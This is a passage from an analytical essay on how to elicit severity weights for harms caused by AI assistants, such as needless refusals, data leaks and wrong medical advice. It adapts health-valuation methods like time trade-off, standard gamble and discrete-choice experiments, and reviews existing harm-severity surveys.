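Suppose a respondent would impose a fine of $100 for the mildest content on her list, $200 for a middling type and $1,000 for the worst. Her fines imply that the worst is 5 times as bad as the middling type and 10 times as bad as the mildest. After rescaling, the three answers are 0, 61,111 and 550,000, which makes the worst appear 9 times as bad as the middling type and the mildest appear harmless.

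The survey offered respondents a true zero, but the rescaling moved zero to each respondent's lowest answer among the 33 types she saw. This preserves the ratios only if that lowest answer was zero. If she thought that everything on her list did some harm, the rescaling removes part of that harm from every answer, which matters most for the mild types. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone's lowest answer had been 5% of the distance between her lowest and highest. Restoring it would add 27,500 to both American scores, and the ratio would fall from almost 15 to 6.4.

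The researchers also capped the top 5% of answers before rescaling, because some respondents typed absurdly large amounts. The cap has the opposite effect to the other adjustment, bringing the worst content closer to everything else. The published averages don't show which adjustment had the larger effect. Dividing each person's answers by their highest answer would also have made the currencies comparable, and it would have preserved the zero point. Jiang and colleagues published the individual responses, so another researcher could do that calculation.

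It is also unclear whether the fines measure only the severity of harm. The researchers chose them on the criminal-justice principle that graver harms deserve graver punishments, but people also punish bad intentions. For a related study, *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation and mental health, and had them sort cards that described harms. They derived eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm seems, including scale, urgency, vulnerability and the poster's intent.

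So a fine for a post probably reflects the damage to a victim, blame for the poster and a guess about how many people are harmed. An analyst who multiplied the fine by the number of people affected would count that number twice. Blame also depends on intent, so a respondent might impose a large fine for deliberately leaking someone's address and a small one for an AI assistant that revealed it by mistake, although the victim is equally exposed in both cases.

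### How steeply does severity rise?

Jiang and colleagues ranked the 66 types of harmful content in each country from mildest to worst and fitted a curve to the scores. An exponential curve fitted well in every country, so each step up the ranking multiplied severity by roughly the same factor. In the United States, each step raised severity by about 2.9%.

A growth rate of 2.9% over 65 steps multiplies severity by about 6.6, but the highest American score is 15 times the lowest. The smooth curve fits the middle of the ranking well but puts clickbait too high and child exploitation imagery too low. An analyst who took weights from the curve would therefore rate the worst content, relative to clickbait, at less than half the severity that the raw averages give.

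The growth rate also differs between countries. By the same calculation, the fitted ratio of worst to mildest is 7.5 in Vietnam but 2.7 in India. Indian respondents may see less difference between clickbait and terrorism, or they may have used the money question differently. The Indian sample may also contain more careless answers, since random answers bring the averages closer together.

The shape of the curve depends on which types of harm are on the list, so it isn't a law about harm. If the researchers had added ten more kinds of spam, every serious harm would have moved up ten places without becoming any worse.

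### Where countries disagree

No two countries produced the same ranking. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The table shows the median rank of some groups of content, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least severe.

| Group of content | All countries | Ranked most severe in | Ranked least severe in |
|---|---|---|---|
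| Vulnerable groups (such as child abuse) | 10 | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm (such as fraud and privacy violations) | 15.5 | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
| Mass-scale harm (such as terrorism) | 23 | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Violence | 31 | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods (such as marijuana sales) | 31.5 | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | Indonesia, Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt, Turkey (61.5) |

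Financial harm, the group that includes privacy violations, ranked fairly high everywhere, with a median rank between 15 and 22 in each country. This gives slight support for using one weight for data leaks worldwide. Countries disagreed much more about single types of content. The sexualisation of minors and the depiction of self-injury each differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. For 18 of the 66 types, the difference was at least 33 places, half the length of the list. Engagement abuse came last or second to last in every country.

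Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence against using one set of rules to moderate content worldwide. But some of the disagreement is probably noise. When scores rise by 2.9% per place, an error of 15% in one average moves a type about five places, and at the Indian rate of 1.5% it moves the type nine places. With about 100 ratings per type and country, errors of that size are plausible, and the gap between the highest and lowest of eight noisy ranks will be large even if the countries agree. Noise may also help explain why the countries seem to agree more about the worst and mildest types than about those in the middle, since a type at the end of the list can move in only one direction.

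Still, noise is unlikely to explain why terrorism and similar harms have a median rank of 15 in Egypt and 42 in Turkey, since each median covers 13 types of content. The researchers offer no explanation and deliberately avoid guessing at cultural reasons. They also note that all the categories came from American companies' rules, so the survey may leave out harms that people elsewhere experience.

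Facebook paid for the study and commented on its design but had no part in the analysis, and the lead researcher later took a job there. Jiang and colleagues don't want platforms to treat the scores as definitive, because ordinary users may not know what a harm leads to. Americans rated the depiction of eating disorders as surprisingly mild, for example, perhaps because people with no direct experience of anorexia think of it as being thin. The researchers suggest putting the same questions to moderators and policy experts.

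### What the AI severity scales permit

Researchers who study AI harms have mostly asked people to choose from fixed levels instead of giving any number they like. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round *Delphi* study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They estimated the harm that a risk might cause by 2030 if nobody took additional measures against it.

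Five risks came out as most severe.

| Risk | Mean level (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five risks have nearly the same mean severity level, but the experts considered a catastrophe 1.7 times as likely from dangerous capabilities as from false information. If a catastrophe is thousands of times worse than the levels below it, the expected harm from dangerous capabilities is also about 1.7 times that from false information. The means don't show this difference because they space the five levels evenly. However, the probabilities have wide 95% intervals, 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 9% to 18% for false information.

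The probabilities depend on where the researchers set the thresholds for severity. In a pilot with six experts, "catastrophic" financial loss began at $10 billion. Some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in such thresholds could move a risk above or below a 10% probability of catastrophe. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale.

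The ranking of risks also depended on how the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use is one of the risks closest to everyday use of an AI assistant. It ranked 8th of 24 when all the experts could name their top three concerns from the full list, but 20th by mean severity. The comparison isn't exact because the two questions had different respondents.

These figures concern what a whole category of risk might do to the world in five years, not the effect of a single output. The rubric covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but does not include the harm done by a needless refusal.

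MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closer to individual failures because it rates reported incidents. A language model reads the reports in the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident from "negligible" to "catastrophic" on 13 kinds of harm. Ten of these come from an existing taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation.

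The result is 13 ordinal ratings per incident, with no weights for comparing one type of harm with another. A reader can count the incidents that caused severe financial harm but can't tell whether one of them is worse than an incident that caused severe psychological harm. The lowest level, "negligible", covers both very little harm of a given type and no reported harm of that type, so it can't be treated as zero. The collection also depends on people sending in reports. Few people are likely to report that a chatbot refused to give them a recipe, so needless refusals will rarely appear in it.

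According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. However, two independent experts may not agree very well. *AI Harmonics* cites research in which the database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings. A model could therefore match the level of agreement between experts and still be wrong about many individual incidents.

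Because of such disagreements, *AI Harmonics* uses only rank order, but it ranks groups of victims rather than events. An analyst ranks groups such as users, workers and vulnerable people by how severe harm to each would be, then counts how often each kind of harm affects each group. A kind of harm gets a high score if it mostly affects groups near the top of the ranking. Leaking a user's email address would count the same as leaking her medical record, because both happen to a user.

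The formula assumes that the groups are equally spaced in severity, even though it uses no explicit severity numbers and is supposed to depend only on the groups' order. Suppose there are three groups, and privacy harms always hit the middle one, while physical harms hit the lowest and the highest equally often. The score is the area under a curve that rises by one third for each group, and it is 0.5 for both kinds of harm. In general, with M groups, the score equals the average rank minus one half, divided by M. Averaging the ranks treats the middle group as exactly halfway between the other two. If harm to the three groups had severities of 1, 2 and 10, physical harms would average 5.5 and privacy harms 2.

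A survey can also tie points on its rating scale to familiar events. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 Americans to imagine uses of AI and rate the possible harms and benefits on eight-point scales. Some points on the harm scale were compared to jaywalking, theft, arson and terrorism, in increasing order. The benefit scale used a free meal, better public transport, saving a life, and stopping a war or curing a disease.

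These comparisons make it more likely that two people who choose the same point have a similar amount of harm in mind. They also show that the steps are unequal, since hardly anyone thinks the gap between jaywalking and theft is as large as the gap between arson and terrorism. Yet the researchers report means, which treat the steps as equal. Uses of AI at work, for example, averaged 5.75 for harm and 4.94 for benefit. We could conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit only if the same point on both scales meant the same amount, so that one arson was as bad as saving one life was good.

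Mun and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how harmful it would be if nobody ever developed the application they had imagined, a question missing from the other scales. These ratings were a better predictor of whether respondents wanted the application developed than their ratings of its direct harms and benefits. People evidently care about losing help that an AI could have given them, and a needless refusal causes a small loss of this kind. But the question was about never developing a whole application, so the answers can't provide a severity weight for a single refused request.

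### Finding one person's weight by comparing classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have developed a method that yields a ratio between the severity of two kinds of failure. They started with *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into categories. A program that screens patients for cancer can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient (a *false positive*) or miss a cancer (a *false negative*). Making it more sensitive reduces missed cancers but causes more false alarms, so engineers choosing its sensitivity need to know how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

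*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed using people's choices to infer how they weigh different classification errors, because people are often inaccurate when they rate quality directly. In *metric elicitation*, a doctor, for example, sees the results of two classifiers and says which she prefers. An algorithm uses her answers to pick the next pair.

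In the simplest version, the doctor is assumed to score a classifier by the formula

a × (healthy patients correctly cleared) + (1 − a) × (cancers correctly found),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A missed cancer is then (1 − a)/a times as bad as a false alarm, and the task is to find a.

The search relies on the fact that this weight, a, equals the probability of cancer above which the program should raise the alarm. If the program estimates that a patient has cancer with probability p, raising the alarm has an expected value of (1 − a) × p, and clearing the patient has an expected value of a × (1 − p). Raising the alarm is better when p is greater than a. A doctor with a weight of 0.2 therefore wants the program to raise the alarm whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 20%. We can find her weight by finding the threshold she likes best.

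Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built a website that runs this search. It starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and shows the user how each would affect 100 patients. She makes four choices, comparing each threshold with the next. If she prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, her favourite threshold must lie between 0 and 0.5, so the program drops the upper half of the range and divides the lower half into 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. If she then prefers 0.125 to both 0 and 0.25, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.25.

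Each round halves the range. After five rounds (20 choices), the range is narrower than 0.05, and the program stops and reports the midpoint. If she has preferred 0.125 all along, her weight is 0.125, and a missed cancer is 0.875/0.125 = 7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Ten people aged 25 to 28 tried it. Each then made 15 more choices between random pairs, so that the researchers could check how often the estimated weight correctly predicted the person's choices.

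| Estimated weight a | Missed cancer ÷ false alarm | People | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7.0 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

The study had no baseline to compare its high match rates with. Everyone agreed that missing a cancer is worse, and that alone may predict many of the choices. A weight of 0.125 for all ten people might have predicted their choices almost as well as their individual weights.

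When asked directly, none of the ten participants could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. They found it easier to compare two sets of results. This supports asking for choices instead of numbers, although it doesn't show that people had a ratio in mind before the search produced one. The participants also said the choices would have been easier with a description of how each mistake affects the patient. Without one, each person had to guess what follows from a false alarm, and different guesses may explain part of the spread from 1.8 to 31.

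The step size limits the largest ratio the search can measure, much as it limits the smallest loss a TTO can measure. When the search stops at 0.031, the true weight could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.047, so a missed cancer could be between 20 and 63 times as bad as a false alarm. When it stops at 0.359, the same uncertainty in the weight puts the ratio between 1.7 and 1.9. If a leak of medical records is hundreds of times as bad as a needless refusal, a search with these steps could not measure the ratio.

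A search that adapts to each answer can also reach the wrong weight. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their search tolerates some noise, but it can only narrow the range. If someone with a weight of 0.125 clicks the wrong button in the first round, the search may discard the half of the range that contains 0.125, and no later answer can restore it. The formula also assumes that the tenth missed cancer is exactly as bad as the first, which the search cannot test.

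Even so, metric elicitation avoids several of the problems with the severity scales. A correct result is a natural zero, the answer is a ratio, and each person's weight can be estimated without fitting a statistical model to the whole sample. An AI assistant that decides whether to refuse a request faces the same kind of trade-off as the cancer program. Its false positives are needless refusals, and its false negatives are harmful answers. People could compare two versions of the assistant by how often each makes either error.

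For several kinds of harm, the search has to find several weights. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the search to classifiers with more than two categories, where some mistakes are worse than others, and to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness to different groups. The study with real users, however, covers only the single-weight version.

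### Choice experiments on chatbots

Researchers have run discrete-choice experiments on chatbots too, but mostly to learn what people want from them. In *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) first asked 414 Americans which ways of communicating matter most and least to them in a healthcare provider. This best-worst scaling identified six features. In a second study, 268 Americans chose between chatbots that combined these features differently. They most wanted a chatbot that practises reflective listening and asks about more than one symptom.

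The researchers chose the six features for the experiment because people in the first study valued them, and they describe them as preferred features, not harms. The experiment can therefore show how people trade one good quality of a chatbot against another, but not how bad it is when a chatbot gives a suicidal user a useless reply. Angermayr and colleagues list poor responses to crises, invented facts and privacy problems among the known weaknesses of such chatbots, but only as background to the study.

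They found only a few earlier preference studies on health chatbots, and these deal with similar qualities, such as accurate information and clear language. In one, South African students valued security, the quality on the list that comes closest to a harm. The experiment by Yi and colleagues included privacy, but its respondents were chatbots.

Results like these are hard to turn into severity weights. Suppose people care twice as much about reflective listening as about clear language. A chatbot that lacks reflective listening is less pleasant to use, but it hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. The experiment would need to include options with a failure, such as a leak or a wrong answer, to produce a severity weight.

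Initial searches found no time trade-off, standard gamble or discrete-choice study that produced severity weights for categories of AI output, and no study of any kind that elicited a weight for needless refusals alongside weights for other harms. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. Researchers in marketing or law could have run one under another name, such as conjoint analysis or willingness to pay, and AI developers may use weights they have never published.

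## Which assumptions of health valuation fail for AI harms?

Nobody appears to have asked respondents such questions about AI harms, so we can test whether the methods carry over from health by writing the questions ourselves and seeing where they stop making sense. Suppose an AI assistant reveals a user's medical history to her employer. Respondents would answer a different question about this leak under each of the three methods.

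- *A trade of time.* You have ten years to live, and an assistant has just revealed your medical history to your employer. How many years without the leak would be equally good?
- *A gamble.* You have a harmless question. Assistant A will certainly refuse to answer it. Assistant B will answer, but it might reveal your medical history to your employer. At what chance of a leak could you no longer choose between them?
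- *A choice between two assistants.* In a year of use, assistant A will refuse 20 of your harmless requests and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing your medical history. Assistant B will refuse 5, and its chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000. Which would you rather use?

If she answers "nine and a half years" to the first question, the leak is a loss of 0.05 on the scale for illness. In the gamble, she is indifferent when the severity of the refusal equals the chance of a leak multiplied by the leak's severity. If that happens at 1 in 500, the leak is 500 times as bad as the refusal. (This is a chained gamble, with the leak in place of death. An ordinary standard gamble (SG) would ask what risk of death she would accept to undo the leak.)

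The third question gives only a limit. If she picks assistant A, she accepts 15 more refusals to lower the chance of a leak by 9 in 10,000. A leak is therefore at least 15 / 0.0009, or about 16,700, times as bad to her as a refusal. Researchers could narrow the range by varying the numbers.

### What could replace full health and death?

Only the time trade-off question needs death as an anchor. The standard gamble and discrete-choice questions need an outcome that counts as harmless, which could be either a fully helpful answer or no answer. The table shows how each option changes some invented severities.

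| Output | Helpful answer = 0 | No answer = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0 | −1 |
| Needless refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong medical advice | 5 | 4 |
| Leak of private data | 10 | 9 |

With the severities in the first column, the two assistants from the earlier example tie at 370. With those in the second column, A scores 58 and B scores 228 if the developer adds up only the failures, because A's 300 refusals now add nothing to its score. An assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0. If she also counts each helpful answer as −1, A and B tie again at −9,630. A developer who treats refusals as harmless therefore has to count the help an assistant gives as well as the harm it does.

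A helpful answer is the safer zero point for the severity scale. But an answer can help the user while harming someone else, such as a person he is stalking, so the zero point should be an answer that helps the user and harms nobody. Respondents should also know what the request was, because refusing to explain the signs of a stroke falls much further short of a helpful answer than refusing to share a recipe.

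Existing severity scales don't have such a zero. The lowest level in the rubric that Saeri and colleagues used covers financial losses from zero to just under $10,000, and privacy outcomes from no breach to a "contained breach of basic data". Most failures of AI assistants would probably belong at that level, along with answers that did no harm.

The scale also needs a unit, which could be a named serious harm such as the leak to an employer. Averaged ratios depend on which harm is set to 1, so the unit should be a harm that people mind about equally. A leak of medical history may be a poor choice, since someone with a stigmatised illness will mind it far more than someone who talks openly about his health. A refusal may also be a poor choice if some users need the assistant much more than others.

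### An output is over in a second

A health state lasts, so respondents to a time trade-off question can imagine living in it for ten years. But when an AI assistant reveals a user's medical history to her employer, the disclosure takes only a moment and its consequences vary. The employer may ignore the message, colleagues may gossip for three months, or the user may lose her job. Respondents can't tell from the question which of these outcomes to imagine.

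Researchers could describe each consequence of a leak as a temporary state, value it, and weight it by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 leaks, 90 have no effect, 9 cause three months of anxiety at a utility weight of 0.8, and 1 causes two years of unemployment and depression at 0.7. Each case of anxiety is a loss of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the case of unemployment and depression is a loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The average loss per leak is then 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0105 QALYs, or about four days of healthy life. More than half of that comes from the 1 leak in 100 that causes unemployment and depression. This calculation leaves out anything people mind about the leak itself, even if nobody acts on it.

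How far the analyst follows the consequences can also change which harm looks worst. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) scores types of harm by how strongly reported incidents concentrate at the severe end of an ordered scale. Financial harm ranks fourth among direct harms, with a score of 0.306 compared with 0.359 for malicious content, but first among the harms that the paper classes as inferred, with a score of 0.368.

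Health economists have tried several ways of valuing short-lived states. *A systematic review of the techniques used to value temporary health states* (Roberts, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) found 36 studies of conditions that last a year or less before the patient recovers. Twelve used conventional methods, and the other 24 adapted them. Researchers gave respondents durations ranging from two hours, for side effects of chemotherapy, to 50 years, for an acute infection.

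Half of the adapted studies used chaining, which replaces death in the question with an intermediate state, and that state caused the most problems. In one study, 59% of respondents gave it a value of zero in the time trade-off (TTO) and 36% did so in the standard gamble (SG). These respondents considered it as bad as death, so chaining did not make the question milder for them. Some patients in the same study preferred the intermediate state to states that were supposed to be better, and in another study some respondents valued it above good health.

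The gamble about the assistants could fail in the same way. If researchers use a leaked medical history as the intermediate harm for valuing a leaked home address, a respondent hiding from a violent ex-partner will prefer even a certain medical leak to the address leak. No probability of the medical leak then balances the two options, so the method can't produce her weight for the address leak. Researchers would have to reverse the gamble and make the leaked address the risky outcome.

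A few studies replaced death with something milder, such as lost sleep or a longer wait. In the waiting trade-off, a patient says how long she would wait for a test result to avoid an unpleasant test. This suits refusals well, because a researcher could ask how many minutes a user would wait for an answer to avoid an immediate refusal. But Roberts and colleagues report that the method works only for very short health states. It would be hard to use for a leak, because the equivalent wait might be a month, and by then the user may no longer need the answer.

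Little evidence supports any of these methods. *A Review and Critique of Methods for Measuring Temporary Health States* identified six methods and found none well tested. *Challenges in Valuing Temporary Health States for Economic Evaluation* found only nine studies that used the chained TTO, mostly with small samples, although it concludes that the method appears feasible. Only six of Roberts and colleagues' 36 studies reported anything about reliability.

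The simplest adaptation is to *prorate*, which means multiplying the yearly loss by the fraction of a year that the state lasts. If a leak causes three months of distress and a refusal causes ten minutes of equally intense distress, prorating makes the leak about 13,000 times as bad. That ratio comes entirely from the durations, so no respondent has to compare the two harms.

People's choices about short illnesses don't follow this rule. Haninger and Hammitt (2010), in *Diminishing Willingness to Pay per Quality-Adjusted Life Year*, asked 2,858 American adults whether they would pay more for a safer brand of chicken, ground beef or deli meat. The food poisoning it helped prevent lasted one, three or seven days and ranged from mild illness to a stay in hospital. The amount people would pay was roughly proportional to duration to the power 0.1, so they would pay only about 21% more to avoid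 seven days of illness than to avoid one. The amount also rose with the loss of health to the power 0.2, so doubling the loss added about 15%.

Perhaps respondents didn't pay attention to how long the illness lasted. Haninger and Hammitt doubt this, because the same people reacted more strongly to differences between tiny probabilities, which are surely harder to grasp than the difference between a day and a week. But the researchers illustrated the probabilities with a picture of 10,000 meals, which may have drawn attention to them. If the answers reflect real preferences, prorating greatly exaggerates long harms relative to short ones.

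### When someone else is harmed

In a TTO or an SG, respondents give up some of their own lifespan or safety to improve their own lives. This works for a leak of the user's own data. It works less well if the assistant reveals a stranger's medical history, and even less well if it spreads false claims before an election.

If asked how many years of their own lives they would give up to protect the stranger, most respondents would probably say none, but that would show the limits of their generosity, not that the leak is harmless. Asking them to imagine being the stranger avoids this problem, at least when there is a single identifiable victim. Respondents need clear instructions about whose place to take, because people interviewed by Scheuerman and colleagues often switched between imagining themselves as the target of harmful content and as someone who sees it. They usually thought the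 target suffered more.

Childbirth raises a similar problem, because inducing labour may protect the baby but increase the mother's risk of a caesarean. *When outcome is a balance* (Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues, 2007) sets out a plan to describe the outcomes for both in one short text and have patients, professionals and laypeople value it by TTO, willingness to pay and discrete-choice experiment (DCE). In the TTO, respondents would give up some of their own lifetime to avoid the combined outcome. The result would be a single number that combines the harm to the mother, the harm to the baby, and how much the respondent would sacrifice for a child. A DCE can list the two harms separately and estimate a coefficient for each.

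A DCE can also cover harm to society if respondents choose as citizens instead of users. They would choose which of two assistants a company should be allowed to release, and one attribute would be the number of strangers whose records each assistant would leak. The person trade-off can make similar comparisons. With both methods, the answers may reflect views about fairness as well as severity.

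### From a refused recipe to mass death

A scale for AI harms might have to run from a needless refusal to an attack that kills thousands. A TTO can't cover that range. With half-year steps and a floor of −1, the smallest nonzero loss a respondent can express is 0.05 and the largest is 2, so she can't rate one harm as more than 40 times as bad as another unless she gives the milder one a loss of zero.

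The gamble and the choice between assistants have no such limit, but they can express large ratios only with very small probabilities. A respondent who treats leak risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as both "practically never" will choose the assistant that refuses less. Her choice implies that a leak is less than 16,700 times as bad as a refusal, even if she thinks it is a million times as bad.

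Both questions also assume that people maximise expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that they rarely do. Some people think very unlikely outcomes shouldn't count, and others dislike risks whose probability is unknown, as it usually is for leaks.

A well-known pair of choices from the economist Allais shows another departure from the theory. In both, people can trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people accept when the 11% chance is all they have. Most decline when they also hold the other 89% chance of $1 million, because they would be giving up a guaranteed $1 million. By analogy, a respondent might accept many refusals from an assistant to keep the chance of a leak at 0% instead of 1%, but far fewer to keep it at 10% instead of 11%. The weight of a leak would then depend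 on whether the survey offered an assistant that never leaks.

Some evidence on small probabilities is encouraging. In Haninger and Hammitt's survey, the safer food reduced the risk of illness from either 2 or 4 in 10,000 meals to 1 in 10,000. The larger reduction was three times the smaller one, and people would pay more for it, but less than three times as much. When the researchers used only the answers to the first price they offered, the amounts were nearly proportional to the reduction. They also report nearly exact proportionality in another study, which used the same kind of picture for fatal risks.

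However, people would not pay detectably more when the food poisoning could kill them. The safer food lowered the risk of death by 1 to 30 in 100 million, so even a well-designed picture may not make such small risks meaningful to people. The probability that any one AI answer contributes to a mass killing is presumably even smaller.

Large numbers of victims cause a similar problem. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects that would save people from floods.

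| Lives saved in the UK | Average spending per life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,000 |

Participants chose to spend less than twice as much money to save 32 times as many people. The £100,000 limit doesn't explain this, because only two or three of the 25 participants reached it for any of these projects. The limit matters for groups of over 10,000, where it alone keeps spending below £10 per life. But the researchers had told participants not to spend more than necessary, so some may have been guessing what flood protection costs instead of deciding what the lives were worth.

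Fear also stops rising beyond a certain number of deaths. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, told people that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. Fear was higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000. In two further experiments, participants said how many deaths it would take to cause each of five levels of fear, and the median for the highest level was 100. A five-point scale based on fear would therefore give almost every disaster with more than 100 deaths the same rating.

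The participants could tell the numbers apart, since they said that losing €1,000 would upset them more than losing €100. Few of them would claim that 1,000 deaths are no worse than 100. How much people fear a local disaster depends partly on the danger to themselves and their friends, so it is a poor measure of total harm.

An analyst could avoid asking about large numbers by having respondents value one death, then multiplying that value by the number of deaths. This counts every life equally, as most people would say we should, although their answers to valuation questions often don't. To compare a refusal with a death, she could chain together smaller comparisons, such as a refusal with wrong advice, wrong advice with a leak, a leak with a serious injury, and a serious injury with a death. But errors multiply along the chain. If each of the four ratios is 50% too high, a death will appear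 about five times as bad relative to a refusal as it should.

### Do a thousand small harms add up to a large one?

Adding up weighted counts assumes that 1,000 refusals are 1,000 times as bad as one. They could be less bad if people get used to refusals, or worse if a user gives up on the assistant and loses its help altogether. It may also matter whether the assistant refuses one person 1,000 times or 1,000 people once each. Researchers could test this by asking respondents to compare a leak with each of these two cases and checking whether the answers match.

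Evidence from other areas suggests that the severity of AI harms often won't simply add up across incidents or people. One expert in Scheuerman and colleagues' study thought a single piece of abusive content did limited harm, but considered an organised flood of it against one person very severe. Participants also tended to think a harm was worse if it affected more people, yet most ranked direct harm to individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults. How often a type of content appeared didn't affect their judgment of its severity, which is convenient for analysts because they count frequency separately.

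Haninger and Hammitt found that the amount people would pay to reduce a risk depended on the unit of counting. They gave some respondents the risk and extra cost per meal, and others the same figures converted to a month of meals. For the same reduction in risk, respondents would pay three times as much when they saw the monthly figures. A similar survey about AI could find that people rate a month of use with ten refusals as much worse than ten times one refusal, simply because they saw the total. Developers would have to decide whether to weight single outputs or whole months.

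Some harms appear only across many outputs. Suppose an assistant that screens job applications recommends 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Nobody can tell from one rejection whether the applicant would have succeeded as a man, and the harm to women as a group shows up only in the difference between the rates. A developer could include that difference as an attribute in a discrete-choice experiment, but can't assign a weight to each rejection and add up the weights.

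Loss of trust similarly depends on the total number of errors. One false answer about voting rules may do little damage, while 100,000 could make people doubt everything they read about the election. The effect on the election result also depends on whether the errors favor the same party. If half of them favor each party, their effects on the result may partly cancel out, though the damage to trust would not. Giving every false answer the same weight ignores both the total number of errors and their direction.

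### Harms that some people won't put a number on

Some people would object to giving certain harms a finite weight, because enough avoided refusals could then justify causing them. They might say that an assistant must never help anyone build a biological weapon, whatever the benefits. They would treat this rule as a *constraint* on what a developer may do to reduce other harms. Someone who refuses every trade in a survey may hold this view.

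The usual reply is that developers have limited time and money, so they have to set priorities anyway. A developer can follow a constraint never to help with a weapon on purpose, but no filter catches every dangerous request. Suppose a stricter filter would stop one more dangerous answer per million requests but cause 50,000 more needless refusals. A developer who rejects it is acting as if one dangerous answer is no worse than 50,000 refusals. Even if she says she doesn't use weights, her choice implies an upper limit on the weight of a dangerous answer relative to a refusal, which nobody gets to examine.

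Defenders of constraints can answer that this number describes a decision and doesn't measure how bad the harm is, since the developer may have lacked staff or misjudged the filter. They can also apply the absolute rule only to what she does, and not to what she fails to prevent. This position is coherent, but making an assistant safer mostly means lowering the chance of failures that nobody intends, and she still has to decide how much each of those reductions is worth.

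A developer could combine the two by setting a maximum rate for a few extreme harms and using weights to compare the assistants that stay below it. Respondents then wouldn't have to trade recipes against mass death. But someone must choose the maximum, and it creates an odd cutoff. If the maximum is one dangerous answer in ten million requests, an assistant just above it fails however helpful it is, and one just below it gets no credit for reducing its rate to zero. To give credit for that reduction, the developer would need a weight for the harm after all.

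## What would a defensible study of AI harm weights look like?

Suppose a developer wants to release whichever of two versions of an assistant would do British users less harm. She commissions a survey to set the weights, uses them to add up each version's failures, and picks one. Her weights are defensible if a colleague who preferred the other version can check every step of the study and say which step he rejects.

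Researchers have to state the purpose of the weights and the population they represent before collecting data. Weights for choosing between two versions of an AI system on behalf of British adults may not suit a court setting compensation, or users in Vietnam. Respondents have to understand the questions, which the researchers can test by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer. The scale needs a zero that means no harm. The researchers should publish the anonymised answers and their code so that others can redo the analysis in their own way. They should also give an uncertainty interval for each weight, because the difference between two versions' total harm scores may be smaller than the error in the weights.

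A discrete-choice experiment (DCE) can meet these requirements. *Conjoint Analysis Applications in Health*, an ISPOR task force report, gives a ten-item checklist for such studies, beginning with the research question and the choice of attributes and levels. The question here could be how many needless refusals British adults consider as bad as one leak, one piece of wrong medical advice, or one invented fact. The study below and its results are invented.

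### Two assistants and 10,000 requests

Respondents imagine that they and 99 other people will each make 100 requests next month. Each respondent chooses which of two assistants will handle all 10,000 requests. The assistants differ in four kinds of failure and one benefit.

| Attribute | What respondents read | Number per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | The assistant refuses a harmless request, and the user spends ten minutes finding the answer elsewhere. | 0, 150 or 300 |
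| Invented fact | The user repeats a made-up fact to colleagues and has to correct it. | 0, 50 or 100 |
| Wrong medical advice | The user takes the wrong dose of a common medicine and is sick for two days. | 0, 15 or 30 |
| Leak | The user's employer learns her medical history. | 0, 6 or 12 |
| Time saved | The answer saves the user an hour of work. | 100, 200 or 300 |

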